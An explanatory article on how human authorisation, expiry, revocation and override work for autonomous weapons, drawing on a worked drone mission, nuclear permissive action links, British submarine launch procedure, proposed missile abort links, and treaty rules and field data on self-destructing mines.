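# Authorisation and human override of autonomous weapons: how permission is given, how it expires or is withdrawn, and what happens when communications fail

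## How a person's authority reaches a weapon that acts by itself

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further human action. Such a weapon need not be new or sophisticated. Landmines fit the definition, as do some of the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

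A soldier with a rifle picks a target and fires at it, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon sets conditions and switches it on, and the weapon then strikes when its sensors detect something that meets those conditions. The ICRC points out that the user will probably not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. Human authority over the weapon therefore depends on what people permitted beforehand and what they can still do to stop it.

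### One mission, from order to attack

Suppose a commander wants to disable the truck-mounted radars of an enemy air-defence unit. The commander holds engagement authority, which is the right of a named person or post to permit an attack. At 13:30 the commander issues an order allowing one armed drone to attack radar vehicles inside a rectangle of six kilometres by four for 40 minutes. That order is the authorisation, and it limits the kind of target, the place and the time.

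At 13:45 the crew at the launch site enter those limits into the drone's computer and set its autonomy mode, which fixes the steps of an attack that the drone may take by itself. This is also when the permission is first checked. In the simplest case, the crew do all the checking, by confirming that the order came from the commander and that they have typed it in correctly. In a more demanding design, the drone also rejects any instructions that arrive without proof of their source.

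The drone reaches the rectangle at 14:00 and the crew activate it. From then on, it can strike without further human action. Its sensors search for a target profile, a generalised description such as the shape of a radar truck and the signal it emits, and at 14:12 they find a match. The software then checks that the object is of the right kind, that it is inside the rectangle, and that the time is before 14:40. A match shows only that the object resembles a radar truck, and the software cannot check whether the commander would still want it hit, given what the commander knows at 14:12.

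Suppose the drone passes over that truck to search for a better target, and at 14:15 headquarters learns that a column of refugees has stopped beside the radars. The commander withdraws the permission by radio, but the message does not arrive if the enemy is jamming the link. The drone then follows its lost-link behaviour, which its makers programmed for when it loses contact with its controller. It might circle without attacking, fly home, or carry on under the permission it already has. The permission expires automatically at 14:40, provided that the drone has the correct time.

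### Who is watching between activation and attack

The order does not specify what the crew do during those 40 minutes. In one arrangement, a person approves each attack. The drone finds a truck, sends a picture and waits, and it does not strike unless the person approves. In a second, an operator supervises. The operator sees what the drone is about to attack and can stop it, but the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines this supervisory role by two conditions: every default course of events produces a decision without the supervisor, and in at least one course the supervisor prevents, changes or overrides that decision. In the third arrangement, no person intervenes after activation.

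When jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs approval for each attack stops attacking, but a supervised drone keeps operating without supervision unless its makers designed it to do otherwise.

Writers usually call these arrangements human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" (or "off the loop"). The phrases come from control engineering, where the loop was a real circuit. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces part of an early diagram in which the circuit between a robot's sensors and motors extends out through a human controller. The metaphor loses that precision when applied to decisions about force, and *Humanwashing* concludes that it conveys little about what control or oversight anyone actually has.

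One problem with the term "in the loop" is that people can use it without saying which loop they mean. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the term, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is keeping the distance, which the driver merely watches. The commander of the drone mission is just as hard to place, because the 13:30 order could fit either of two views that DiNapoli cites. The jurist James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

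The labels also set no standard for what the person does. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as in the loop just as much as someone who studies the target before deciding. The US Army's C-RAM system detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target before the system fires, but the operator has so little time that some critics, DiNapoli reports, consider them out of the loop altogether.

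The same weapon can also be used with different degrees of human control. The American company Anduril has advertised its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, as Just Security reports. The drone could carry out the whole mission by itself but was not allowed to under policy. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, notes that human involvement can change during an operation. The Pentagon's categories depend on a narrower question, whether an operator selected the target (semi-autonomous) or the weapon did (autonomous).

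### The duty to stop an attack

The power to stop an attack matters in law as well as in tactics. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places its duties in attack on people, who remain answerable whatever the machine does. The ICRC paper sets out the duties that bear on autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilian objects or civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker should expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, including cancelling or suspending an attack, where feasible, once they learn that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be disproportionate.

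Distinction is comparatively easy to apply to radar trucks. A military radar is a military objective by its nature, and that will hardly change in 40 minutes, whereas a utility truck that carried soldiers in the morning may carry fleeing families by noon. Proportionality is harder to judge because it depends on who is near the radar truck when the drone strikes.

Views differ on when the attack begins. The ICRC's view is that it begins at activation, because the weapon needs no human decision after that. On this reading, the commander must judge in advance every strike the drone could make anywhere in the rectangle until 14:40, and must allow for changes that a reasonable person could foresee. Limits on area and time make this judgement feasible by keeping the possibilities few enough for a person to think through.

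However, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack requires only what is feasible, and a commander who cannot reach the drone cannot feasibly stop it. Read laxly, the rule would demand least of whoever used the least controllable weapon. The ICRC's answer is that if the commander could feasibly have chosen another weapon that let a person intervene before the strike, the rules on precautions may require that choice. The ICRC also wants designers to build in a way for the user to deactivate the weapon in time. Where they do not, it wants the weapon to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. It adds that such features do not by themselves discharge the user's duty.

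Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, takes a less strict view, arguing that it can be permissible to use weapons that select and engage targets without human input or oversight at the time. "Meaningful human control" is the disputed standard that people must keep enough control over force to answer for it. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that the term is too vague and that real control cannot mean "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch". Both disputes concern how much a stop control is worth, which is a separate question from whether it works.

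### A clock, a link or a hand on the switch

A permission expires at a time or on a condition fixed in advance. The weapon needs a clock, or a position sensor if the condition is leaving the rectangle. It needs no message, so expiry still works when the radio is jammed. But expiry does not adjust to events. With refugees beside the trucks at 14:15, a permission that expires at 14:40 ends 25 minutes too late. The commander could have allowed only ten minutes, but then the drone might have found nothing.

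Just Security describes a case in which permission becomes outdated well before any deadline. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and a time limit on that approval would not settle whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one.

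Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission before it expires, lets a commander act on news of this kind, but only if the commander learns the news in time and has a link to the drone. If the link is intermittent, a commander who sends a withdrawal and hears nothing back cannot tell whether the order failed to arrive or only the drone's acknowledgement did. It would be prudent to treat the drone as still dangerous.

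An override is a human action that stops or changes what the weapon is doing, whatever its permission allows. The most robust form is the local physical override, a switch, key or power cut at the weapon or launcher that works without radio or the weapon's software. It requires a person within reach. At 13:45 any member of the crew can disconnect the drone's battery. At 14:15 the drone is kilometres away over hostile ground, and an operator who wants to break off its dive must do so by radio, which has the same weaknesses as revocation. If the weapon is a gun bolted to a vehicle, somebody may be close enough to use the local override, but that person may also be in the line of fire.

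An operator can override one attack without revoking the drone's permission to attack, even when both commands travel over the same link. If the operator steers the drone away from a truck at 14:16, that attack stops, but the permission still stands, and the drone may find and attack another truck at 14:20.

### Orders and keys

All this assumes that the permission in the drone's computer is the one the commander gave. Procedural authorisation secures this through rules that people follow: orders, rules of engagement (standing instructions on when and against what a force may fire), and two-person rules, under which no one can approve the act alone. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the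 sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage.

An article on The Cove, a professional discussion site of the Australian Army, shows how little procedure a commander can have to rely on under pressure. An AI system supplied by an ally recommends a target, and the commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. The commander has no set procedure and has to ask whether the allies' standard or Australia's applies. The article proposes, among other remedies, that a second authority must agree to AI-recommended strikes above some threshold, such as a given level of expected civilian harm. The system in this example only recommends targets, but the same weakness applies to weapons that attack by themselves, because procedure binds only the people involved. A drone cannot detect whether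 the legal officer gave advice or the second authority agreed, and it will respond in the same way to commands from an enemy who has captured the control station.

With cryptographic authorisation, the weapon itself checks that an order is genuine and unaltered. The order's sender has a secret key, a very long number perhaps sealed inside a device at headquarters. Before launch, the crew load the drone with a mathematically related number, the public key, which need not be secret. The device at headquarters uses the secret key and the text of the order to compute a digital signature, a code that travels with the order. The drone then runs a calculation on the order, the signature and the public key. If somebody has changed 40 minutes to 400 along the way, the calculation fails and the drone rejects the order. Without the secret key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes.

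A valid signature proves that the secret key signed this exact text. It does not prove that the rightful holder was using the key, that the order was lawful or sensible, or that it is recent. Suppose the enemy records Monday's signed order as it goes out by radio and transmits it again on Tuesday, when the commander's own radar trucks have moved into the rectangle. The signature on this replayed message passes because nothing in it is forged. A drone can guard against replayed messages by rejecting any order whose serial number it has already accepted, or by sending headquarters a new random number that the signed reply must contain, though the second method needs a two-way link.

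Another defence is to write the date and time into the order before signing it, but this requires a clock that both sides can trust. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warned that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance of when the key was used unless that time can be trusted to be accurate. NIST (2025) has since withdrawn the guidance, but the reasoning still applies. If the drone takes its time from satellite navigation, an enemy who counterfeits the satellite signals may be able to hold its clock at 14:20, so that the permission never expires. An onboard counter that starts at activation and accepts no outside correction is harder to manipulate, but it measures only elapsed time and cannot establish the date.

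A message withdrawing permission needs a signature too, or the enemy could forge one and call off the attack. But a signature does not help the message arrive, and the enemy can jam it without having the signing key.

To compare one weapon with another on all this, an observer needs the answers to five questions:

1. Who permits the attack, and does that person approve a single target or a whole class of targets?
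2. How does the weapon check the permission, if it checks at all and does not simply obey whoever is at the controls?
3. When does the permission end if nobody does anything further?
4. Who can withdraw it early, and by what route does the withdrawal reach the weapon?
5. What does the weapon do in silence, when no message gets through in either direction?

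## Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), coded locks inside the weapons that prevent them from arming until someone enters the correct code. The officials who ordered these locks had to decide who should hold authority over a weapon far from headquarters, and what should happen to the weapon if communication with headquarters failed. Drone missions raise the same two questions, although a nuclear missile is not an autonomous weapon, because people choose its target before launch and it goes where they aimed it.

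### Warheads on allied airfields

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons in several NATO countries, some of them for allied forces to deliver. American inspectors who visited the bases found that US control could be weak. At a German airfield, a loaded aircraft was ready for take-off with a German pilot in the cockpit, and the only American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot decided to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

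*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which President Kennedy issued on 6 June 1962, committed the US government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. Kennedy was acting on a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty: stop a lone psychotic, meet the legal and political requirement of US control, prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle, and make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already dealt partly with the lone psychotic. The last aim was out of reach until engineers could build weapons that destroyed themselves when somebody tried to get round the lock.

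Wiesner estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs carried by allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost about $23 million and also covered all the American forces' own weapons committed to NATO in Europe, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. In March 1963 the National Security Council gave the work priority over almost everything else in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

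Senior American generals took the order as a sign that Kennedy distrusted them. According to *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, they misread it, and the real worries were the host countries and the chance that Warsaw Pact troops would overrun a base before anyone could use or evacuate its weapons. Wiesner's memo gives the generals' view some support, because it lists unauthorised use by "our own" forces among the dangers, alongside use by allies.

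### A number held somewhere else

The US government keeps the details of PALs secret, but the outline is public. The troops who guard the weapon do not normally have the code. A higher command holds it, so a soldier, an ally or a thief who has the weapon still needs the code from that command.

Rules, rather than the lock itself, determine which level of command holds the numbers that open it. Wiesner pointed out that any level could hold them, including, if necessary, the American officer with custody of the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to fire as it had been without a lock. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the US Senate, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) ranks the lock's hardware below the "software", meaning the rules about who has the codes and who may pass them on, and ranks both below the people who carry out the rules.

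A machine could quickly try all one million combinations of a six-digit code, so later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. A thief with ten guesses would have one chance in 100,000. The thief could also try to bypass the lock, so designers placed it deep in the chain of parts that arm the weapon, and later weapons disable themselves if somebody tampers with them. The first locks offered much less protection. Wiesner's plan gave some bombs only a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and kept the plugs in self-destruct safes.

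A PAL code only unlocks the weapon. Unlike the commander's order in the drone example, it sets no limits on target, place or time. The order to use the weapon is a separate message, which the crew must authenticate themselves.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the rightful authority orders their use, and must never explode by accident or without an order. If they were unreliable, an enemy might hope to disarm the country by striking first, and a single accidental or unauthorised explosion could set off a nuclear war. Feaver calls the conflict between these requirements the always/never dilemma. He holds that it has no permanent solution, because measures that help meet one requirement can weaken the other, and the right balance changes with technology and the state of the world.

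A PAL moves the balance towards never, because it adds one more thing that has to go right before the weapon works. If the code does not arrive, the weapon stays inert. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", leaving the country unable to respond. The lock behaves the same way in both cases. The result is good if no code came because nobody ordered an attack, but bad if the enemy has killed everyone who could order one.

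Wiesner proposed releasing the numbers to the American custodians in the field if necessary, which would restore the weapons' readiness. But this would most likely be necessary during high tension and combat, when Wiesner wanted the lock to restrain the troops. Giving lower commanders authority in advance creates the same problem. It may frustrate an enemy who plans a first strike, Feaver notes, but it raises the risk that someone confused in battle will use a weapon without permission.

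Tight control can also undermine itself. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions, which may even leave subordinates unable to do their jobs, give them a stronger motive to find work-arounds that their commanders may not know about. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told the best-known story of this kind when he wrote that the secret code for launching American missiles had been 00000000. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin objected that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems", the separate devices that guard the launch of a missile. The correction matters to the history of PALs, but a code of eight zeros would be a poor safeguard in either device.

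### Submarines without locks

British missile submarines have no PALs. In *United Kingdom* (2019), Rear Admiral John Gower, formerly the senior policy official for Britain's nuclear command system, attributes this to the country's small size. One overwhelming strike might kill the prime minister and every deputy and wreck the communications network. A submarine that needed a code from London could then never fire, so each one carries everything it needs to launch its missiles.

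Procedure takes the place of a coded lock. Only the prime minister, or a nominated deputy if the prime minister is dead, can order a launch. The firing message specifies the targets, date and time, limits that a PAL code does not carry. Two authenticated operators handle the message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the commanding officer authenticate and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. These match the sets that officers used in the prime minister's presence.

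In 2007 the BBC reported that a British submarine commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. The Ministry of Defence replied that PAL-type safeguards "are not relevant" because a launch takes a coordinated effort by key individuals from a crew of 150 (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). This requirement makes it hard for one rogue officer to launch, but it protects less well against a launch by a crew that has been deceived. The ministry did not specify how many of the 150 have to take part.

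The prime minister writes letters of last resort, which instruct the commanders of Britain's Trident submarines on what to do if the government is gone. *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* (Forces News) describes four identical handwritten notes, one for each submarine, kept in a safe inside another safe. Only the sitting prime minister knows what they contain. The options reportedly include retaliating, sailing to Australia, placing the submarine under American command, and leaving the decision to the commanding officer. This list comes from a *Guardian* article cited in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026). When Britain changed prime ministers in July 2026, Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence for documents that would confirm the list, and the ministry said it had none.

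A letter of last resort is an authorisation written in advance for a total loss of communications. No published account gives it an expiry date. It stands until a new letter replaces it, and the Ministry of Defence told Pashby that the old letters are not kept. When communications are lost, the letter takes effect only after the commanding officer has completed what Gower calls a "most complex and exhaustive process" to establish that a devastating strike has probably occurred. This process has many stages and takes considerable time. The crew cannot shorten it by calling home, because the submarine almost never transmits, to avoid revealing its position. If the letter orders retaliation, there may be nobody left to withdraw the order.

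The arrangement favours making sure the weapons always work when ordered, while still guarding against unauthorised use. This is possible because the submarine is hard to find and has time. A bomb at a forward airfield, with enemy troops a few hours away, has neither advantage.

### Taking back a launch

The US Air Force requires redundant software safeguards that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to an article from the Arms Control Association. Once a missile has launched, nobody can stop it. A PAL controls arming and has no role after launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that commanders can call back bombers but not missiles, and that missiles carry no self-destruct mechanism for a mistaken launch. For a British prime minister too, "a decision to launch is a decision to detonate", according to Gower.

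Gower concludes that a prime minister in any doubt should hold back the firing order until the last safe moment, because a message cancelling the strike may not reach the submarine before the launch time.

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed making it possible to revoke a launch while the missile was in flight. He started from a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that, after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the country responsible would make every effort to destroy the weapon or render it harmless. He found no sign in archives or from former officials that the US government had studied how to do this, although range safety officers could already destroy missiles on test flights.

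Frankel named the proposed system the destructive action link. Satellites or sensors near the silo would detect a launch and alert a control centre, where somebody would decide whether it was authorised. If it was not, the centre would destroy the missile or its warheads with a coded signal sent through satellites, and tell the threatened country what had happened. Only people with authority to launch may order destruction, because only they can say which launches are unauthorised. If they delegate the authority to launch, they must delegate the authority to destroy to the same level.

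Simply disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the threatened country would still see it coming on radar and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted the weapon destroyed where the other side could observe it, preferably in space. A cruise missile, which flies for hours and steers itself, could instead turn towards an empty stretch of ocean and climb to where radar could follow it.

### A signal the enemy might steal

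American commanders had already rejected the idea. General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, warned that a recall or self-destruct device would let an enemy agent with the right knowledge "dud" the weapons (Allen and Levin, 2024, *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, citing a history by Eric Schlosser). They feared the Soviets might learn to blow up the whole American force in mid-air. In terms of the always/never dilemma, the danger was on the "always" side, because a device that could stop a mistaken launch could also stop a deliberate one.

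Frankel argued that an enemy would be very unlikely to guess the destruct code, a random string of 32 binary digits with about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepts only *n* tries and there are *N* possible codes, the enemy's chance of guessing correctly is *n*/*N*. Even 100 tries would give a chance of about one in 43 million, and the receiver would listen only for a short part of the flight. A random code also has no patterns for codebreakers to analyse, whereas they might learn to recognise the words in repeated encrypted orders.

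Staff would change the codes regularly, which would mean sending new ones between the missile field and the control centre. Frankel used a one-time pad for this, a random key held at both ends. The sender compares the code and the key digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. The code 011010 and the key 110110 give 010011, which is useless to an eavesdropper. The receiver compares 010011 with the same key and recovers 011010.

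Theft of the codes is harder to rule out. Frankel proposed storing them in groups at separate hardened sites and splitting individual codes so that a spy would need pieces from more than one place. He conceded that these measures could not eliminate the risk of espionage, and McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Frankel therefore added a disable code, which the control centre could send once the president had irrevocably decided on nuclear war. It would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism, making a stolen destruct code useless.

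This answers Power well, but it gives up the ability to recall a weapon. Once the disable code had been used, a president who learned that the attack was a mistake could not stop it. The proposal would still protect against accidental and unauthorised launches in peacetime and in a crisis, the danger that prompted it.

The retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted disliked the scheme, mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They disliked PALs more, and would rather let somebody else reverse a launch than prevent it. In 1990 thousands of weapons on US Navy vessels still had no PALs.

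A working recall might also make leaders more willing to launch. Being able to recall an intercontinental missile would give them about 20 more minutes to find out whether a reported attack was real. Frankel thought this would make a threat to launch on warning more credible and so a better deterrent. He acknowledged that a president might use the recall to "play chicken", but considered that unrealistic. Gower's rule is safer wherever the radio link is in doubt, because a leader who launches early in reliance on a recall cannot stop the missile if the message fails to reach it.

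The United States has never built such a system. Allen and Levin, a retired Marine Corps general and a technology executive, argue that modern encryption has removed Power's objection, and want a one-way abort link in Sentinel, the programme to replace America's land-based missiles. They would set the codes just before launch, to leave a spy little time to steal them. Their case depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's electronics, and the link would not work near the end of the flight, when hot gas around the falling warhead blocks radio.

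### From warheads to drones

The principle behind the PAL, that having a weapon should not be enough to use it, applies to any weapon. Applying it to drones is difficult partly because there are so many of them. Wiesner said that delivering the codes could be very simple or very complex, depending on who held them and how many different codes the weapons used. A single leak would unlock thousands of drones if they all shared one code, but if each had its own, headquarters would have to get the right code to the right launch crew during a battle. The Davy Crockett, a small missile that troops might use far forward, was the only weapon for which the 1962 plan had no hardware. Electronics have shrunk since then, but drones are routinely used at the front.

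Drones also fall into enemy hands. Soldiers guard nuclear weapons, and a PAL has to hold out only until they recover a stolen one. A drone may crash on enemy territory on any mission, and the enemy's engineers can take it apart at leisure. Frankel's missile contains the same secret number as the control centre, so a drone built that way would reveal the number if captured. A drone that checks digital signatures avoids this because it holds only the public key. The Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* reports an unproven account that public-key cryptography descends from the 1962 order.

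Limits on wrong tries also work poorly on drones. Someone trying to break a PAL needs to be at the weapon, but a drone receives orders by radio, so an enemy could transmit nonsense until the drone had used up its tries and stopped accepting real orders. Frankel had less reason to worry about interference with a destruct signal, because the country under the missile would want the signal to arrive. A drone's enemy might also want a withdrawal of permission to get through, but it can't tell one from an order to attack something else, so it will probably jam both.

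Even a perfect lock would control less of what a drone does than of what a nuclear weapon does, because somebody has already chosen the nuclear weapon's target when a president releases it. A code that the drone crew enter at 13:45 can ensure that only the commander starts the hunt, but it does not affect which truck the software picks at 14:12 or who is standing beside it.

Drone designers have an easier task in one respect. A drone that fails to attack misses a target, whereas a nuclear force that fails to respond may leave a country without its deterrent. The need for a drone to "always" work is therefore weaker, and designers can more readily let it stop attacking when it loses contact. This is less true of a thousand drones that depend on the same link. If jamming can disable all of them at once, their commanders have the motive Feaver describes for finding a work-around, and the simplest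 is to let the drones carry on without the link. A drone that does so is acting on sealed orders, much as a British submarine would, but it has no commanding officer to work out what the silence means before the orders are followed.

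## Mines that must disarm themselves: expiry written into law

The person who lays a mine gives permission once. After that, the mine needs no communications link and nobody present, and it will explode under whoever or whatever sets off its fuze. With most mines, nobody can withdraw the permission. States that wanted to limit the danger therefore made the permission expire, and the treaties on mines contain the fullest rules on expiry for any kind of weapon.

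### Drifting mines and the one-hour rule

The heavy use of sea mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 persuaded governments that neutral shipping needed protection, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*, a note in a Swedish legal database. They agreed a treaty in 1907, and its preamble, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, says that it was not possible to ban automatic contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them. The treaty instead requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid it stops controlling it, a moored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

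A drifting mine may stay live for at most an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. This is an early rule on lost-link behaviour. The rules for moored mines and torpedoes need no time limit. Permission to use a moored mine ends when it breaks loose, because it has then left the place where somebody decided to put it, much as a drone might stray outside its authorised area.

The treaty is much weaker on moored mines that stay in place. Belligerents promise to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", but the treaty does not define that limit. States whose mines lacked the necessary mechanisms had to convert them as soon as possible, also without a deadline. The whole treaty applies only if every belligerent in a war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since, and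 that it does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The treaty still influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

### Thirty days, then 120

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical limits on how many land mines may remain active after a given time. It has been in force since December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' record of the treaty's status, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. The strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. Each mine must also have a back-up feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

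The share of mines still working after 120 days is the share that fail to self-destruct multiplied by the share of those in which the back-up also fails. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the maximum allowed, the back-up can fail in at most 1% of those, because 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, the limit at 120 days. Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after the first month, but at most ten could still work after 120 days. A manufacturer with a better self-destruct mechanism could use a less reliable back-up. If only 2% of mines failed to self-destruct, the back-up could fail in 5% of those.

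The figure for *b* has to come from mines whose first mechanism has already failed. Suppose a laboratory finds that the back-up fails in 1% of mines fresh from the factory. Multiplying by that 1% is valid only if the first failure does not make the second more likely. The calculation would be wrong if a hard landing could damage both mechanisms, or if both depended on the same part.

The Protocol avoids much of this problem by using self-deactivation as the back-up to self-destruction. A self-destruct mechanism blows the mine up, whereas self-deactivation makes it inoperable through the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. A self-destruct timer must keep counting, send a current and set off a detonator, and a fault at any of these steps can leave a live mine. Self-deactivation only requires the battery to run down. If the fuze needs electricity to fire, a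 flat battery leaves the mine unable to attack, and the usual battery faults, such as leaks and bad contacts, only make this happen sooner. A battery that dies early stops the self-destruct timer, but it also disables the mine. The dangerous fault is a battery that lasts longer than its designers expected. Battery exhaustion does not disable a mine whose fuze is purely mechanical.

States with older mines could put off full compliance for up to nine years, but during that time the Protocol still required hand-laid mines to meet at least the standard for self-deactivation. Deactivation leaves the explosive in the ground, and someone who finds the mine cannot see that its battery is flat. Self-destruction gets rid of the mine itself, which is a reason to want both mechanisms.

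Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need neither mechanism if they are in a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitor and clear before leaving. Human supervision takes the place of expiry, but it can be lost, as a radio link can. If an enemy attack forces an army off the ground, the army is excused from guarding and clearing the mines for as long as it cannot do so, and they stay live, unguarded and with no expiry date.

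The rules are also looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines. These need an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the rules set no percentages. The back-up should stop the mine from working when it no longer serves its military purpose, wording close to what the ICRC and others have proposed for autonomous weapons. A timer cannot detect that moment, so someone has to guess in advance how many hours or days the mine will serve its purpose.

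### Counting duds in Lebanon

All these figures describe how a mine should perform. The best field study of self-destruction concerns a related weapon, the Israeli M85, a bomblet that an artillery shell releases in batches of 49. It should explode on hitting the ground. If it does not, a slow-burning delay inside it should set it off a few seconds later. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported the manufacturer's claim that fewer than 1% would be left as duds. British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74%.

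In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked these claims in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired the bomblets in 2006. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that campaigned for a ban on cluster munitions. They used spent shell parts to work out how many shells had opened over each site, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Clearance teams searched for duds on and below the surface, and the researchers added those that Lebanese soldiers had already removed from known positions. They got firm results at three sites.

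| Site | Shells counted | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at most 4 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together that is 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or about 11%. The sample is small and biased towards high failure rates, because clearance teams learned of a site only when somebody reported unexploded bomblets there. Still, at a 1% failure rate the three shells at CBU 805 should have left one or two duds, and the teams found 17. The researchers also excluded shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened. If they had included three such shells at CBU 601 Alpha, the rate there would have been 25%.

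Earlier tests had produced much lower failure rates. In 2006 the Norwegian military fired 9,408 M85s onto hard gravel and found 104 duds, a rate of 1.11%. The rate was low mostly because the ordinary impact fuze nearly always works on hard ground, so the self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed. Only 35 mechanisms had to act in the whole trial, and nine of them failed. Without any self-destruct mechanism there would have been 26 more duds and a failure rate of 1.38%.

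The design of the M85 also violates the assumption behind the multiplication, that the failures are independent. Its delay starts to burn only as the bomblet arms, so a bomblet that jams before then has neither a working impact fuze nor a working self-destruct mechanism. Both use the same detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both. About half the duds King and colleagues found from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both mechanisms had failed. The Lebanese results cast doubt on self-destruction, but they do not test the Protocol's second stage, because the M85 has no battery that must run down.

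### American mines in Kuwait

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, reported that US forces used 117,634 scatterable mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly all were Gators, which aircraft drop in clusters. Crews could set them to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and their batteries were supposed to be flat within 120 days. The Pentagon said the self-destruct mechanism was 99.99% reliable, which would mean that about 12 of the mines failed to destroy themselves.

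Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported 1,977. It had more than 500 trained staff, including about 150 retired US military bomb-disposal specialists. Kuwait paid it by the area cleared, so it had no financial reason to inflate the count. A Pentagon official who managed mine programmes visited the operation and judged the methods and records thorough and accurate.

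The Department of Defense rejected the data, pointing out that the company had reported 746 duds of one anti-tank type, the RAAM, although US forces had fired only 432. This serious discrepancy suggests either that the company misidentified some ordnance or that the military's firing records were incomplete. It does not justify the 99.99% claim, because excluding every RAAM still leaves 1,231 mines, about a hundred times as many as the Pentagon's figure implied for the entire war.

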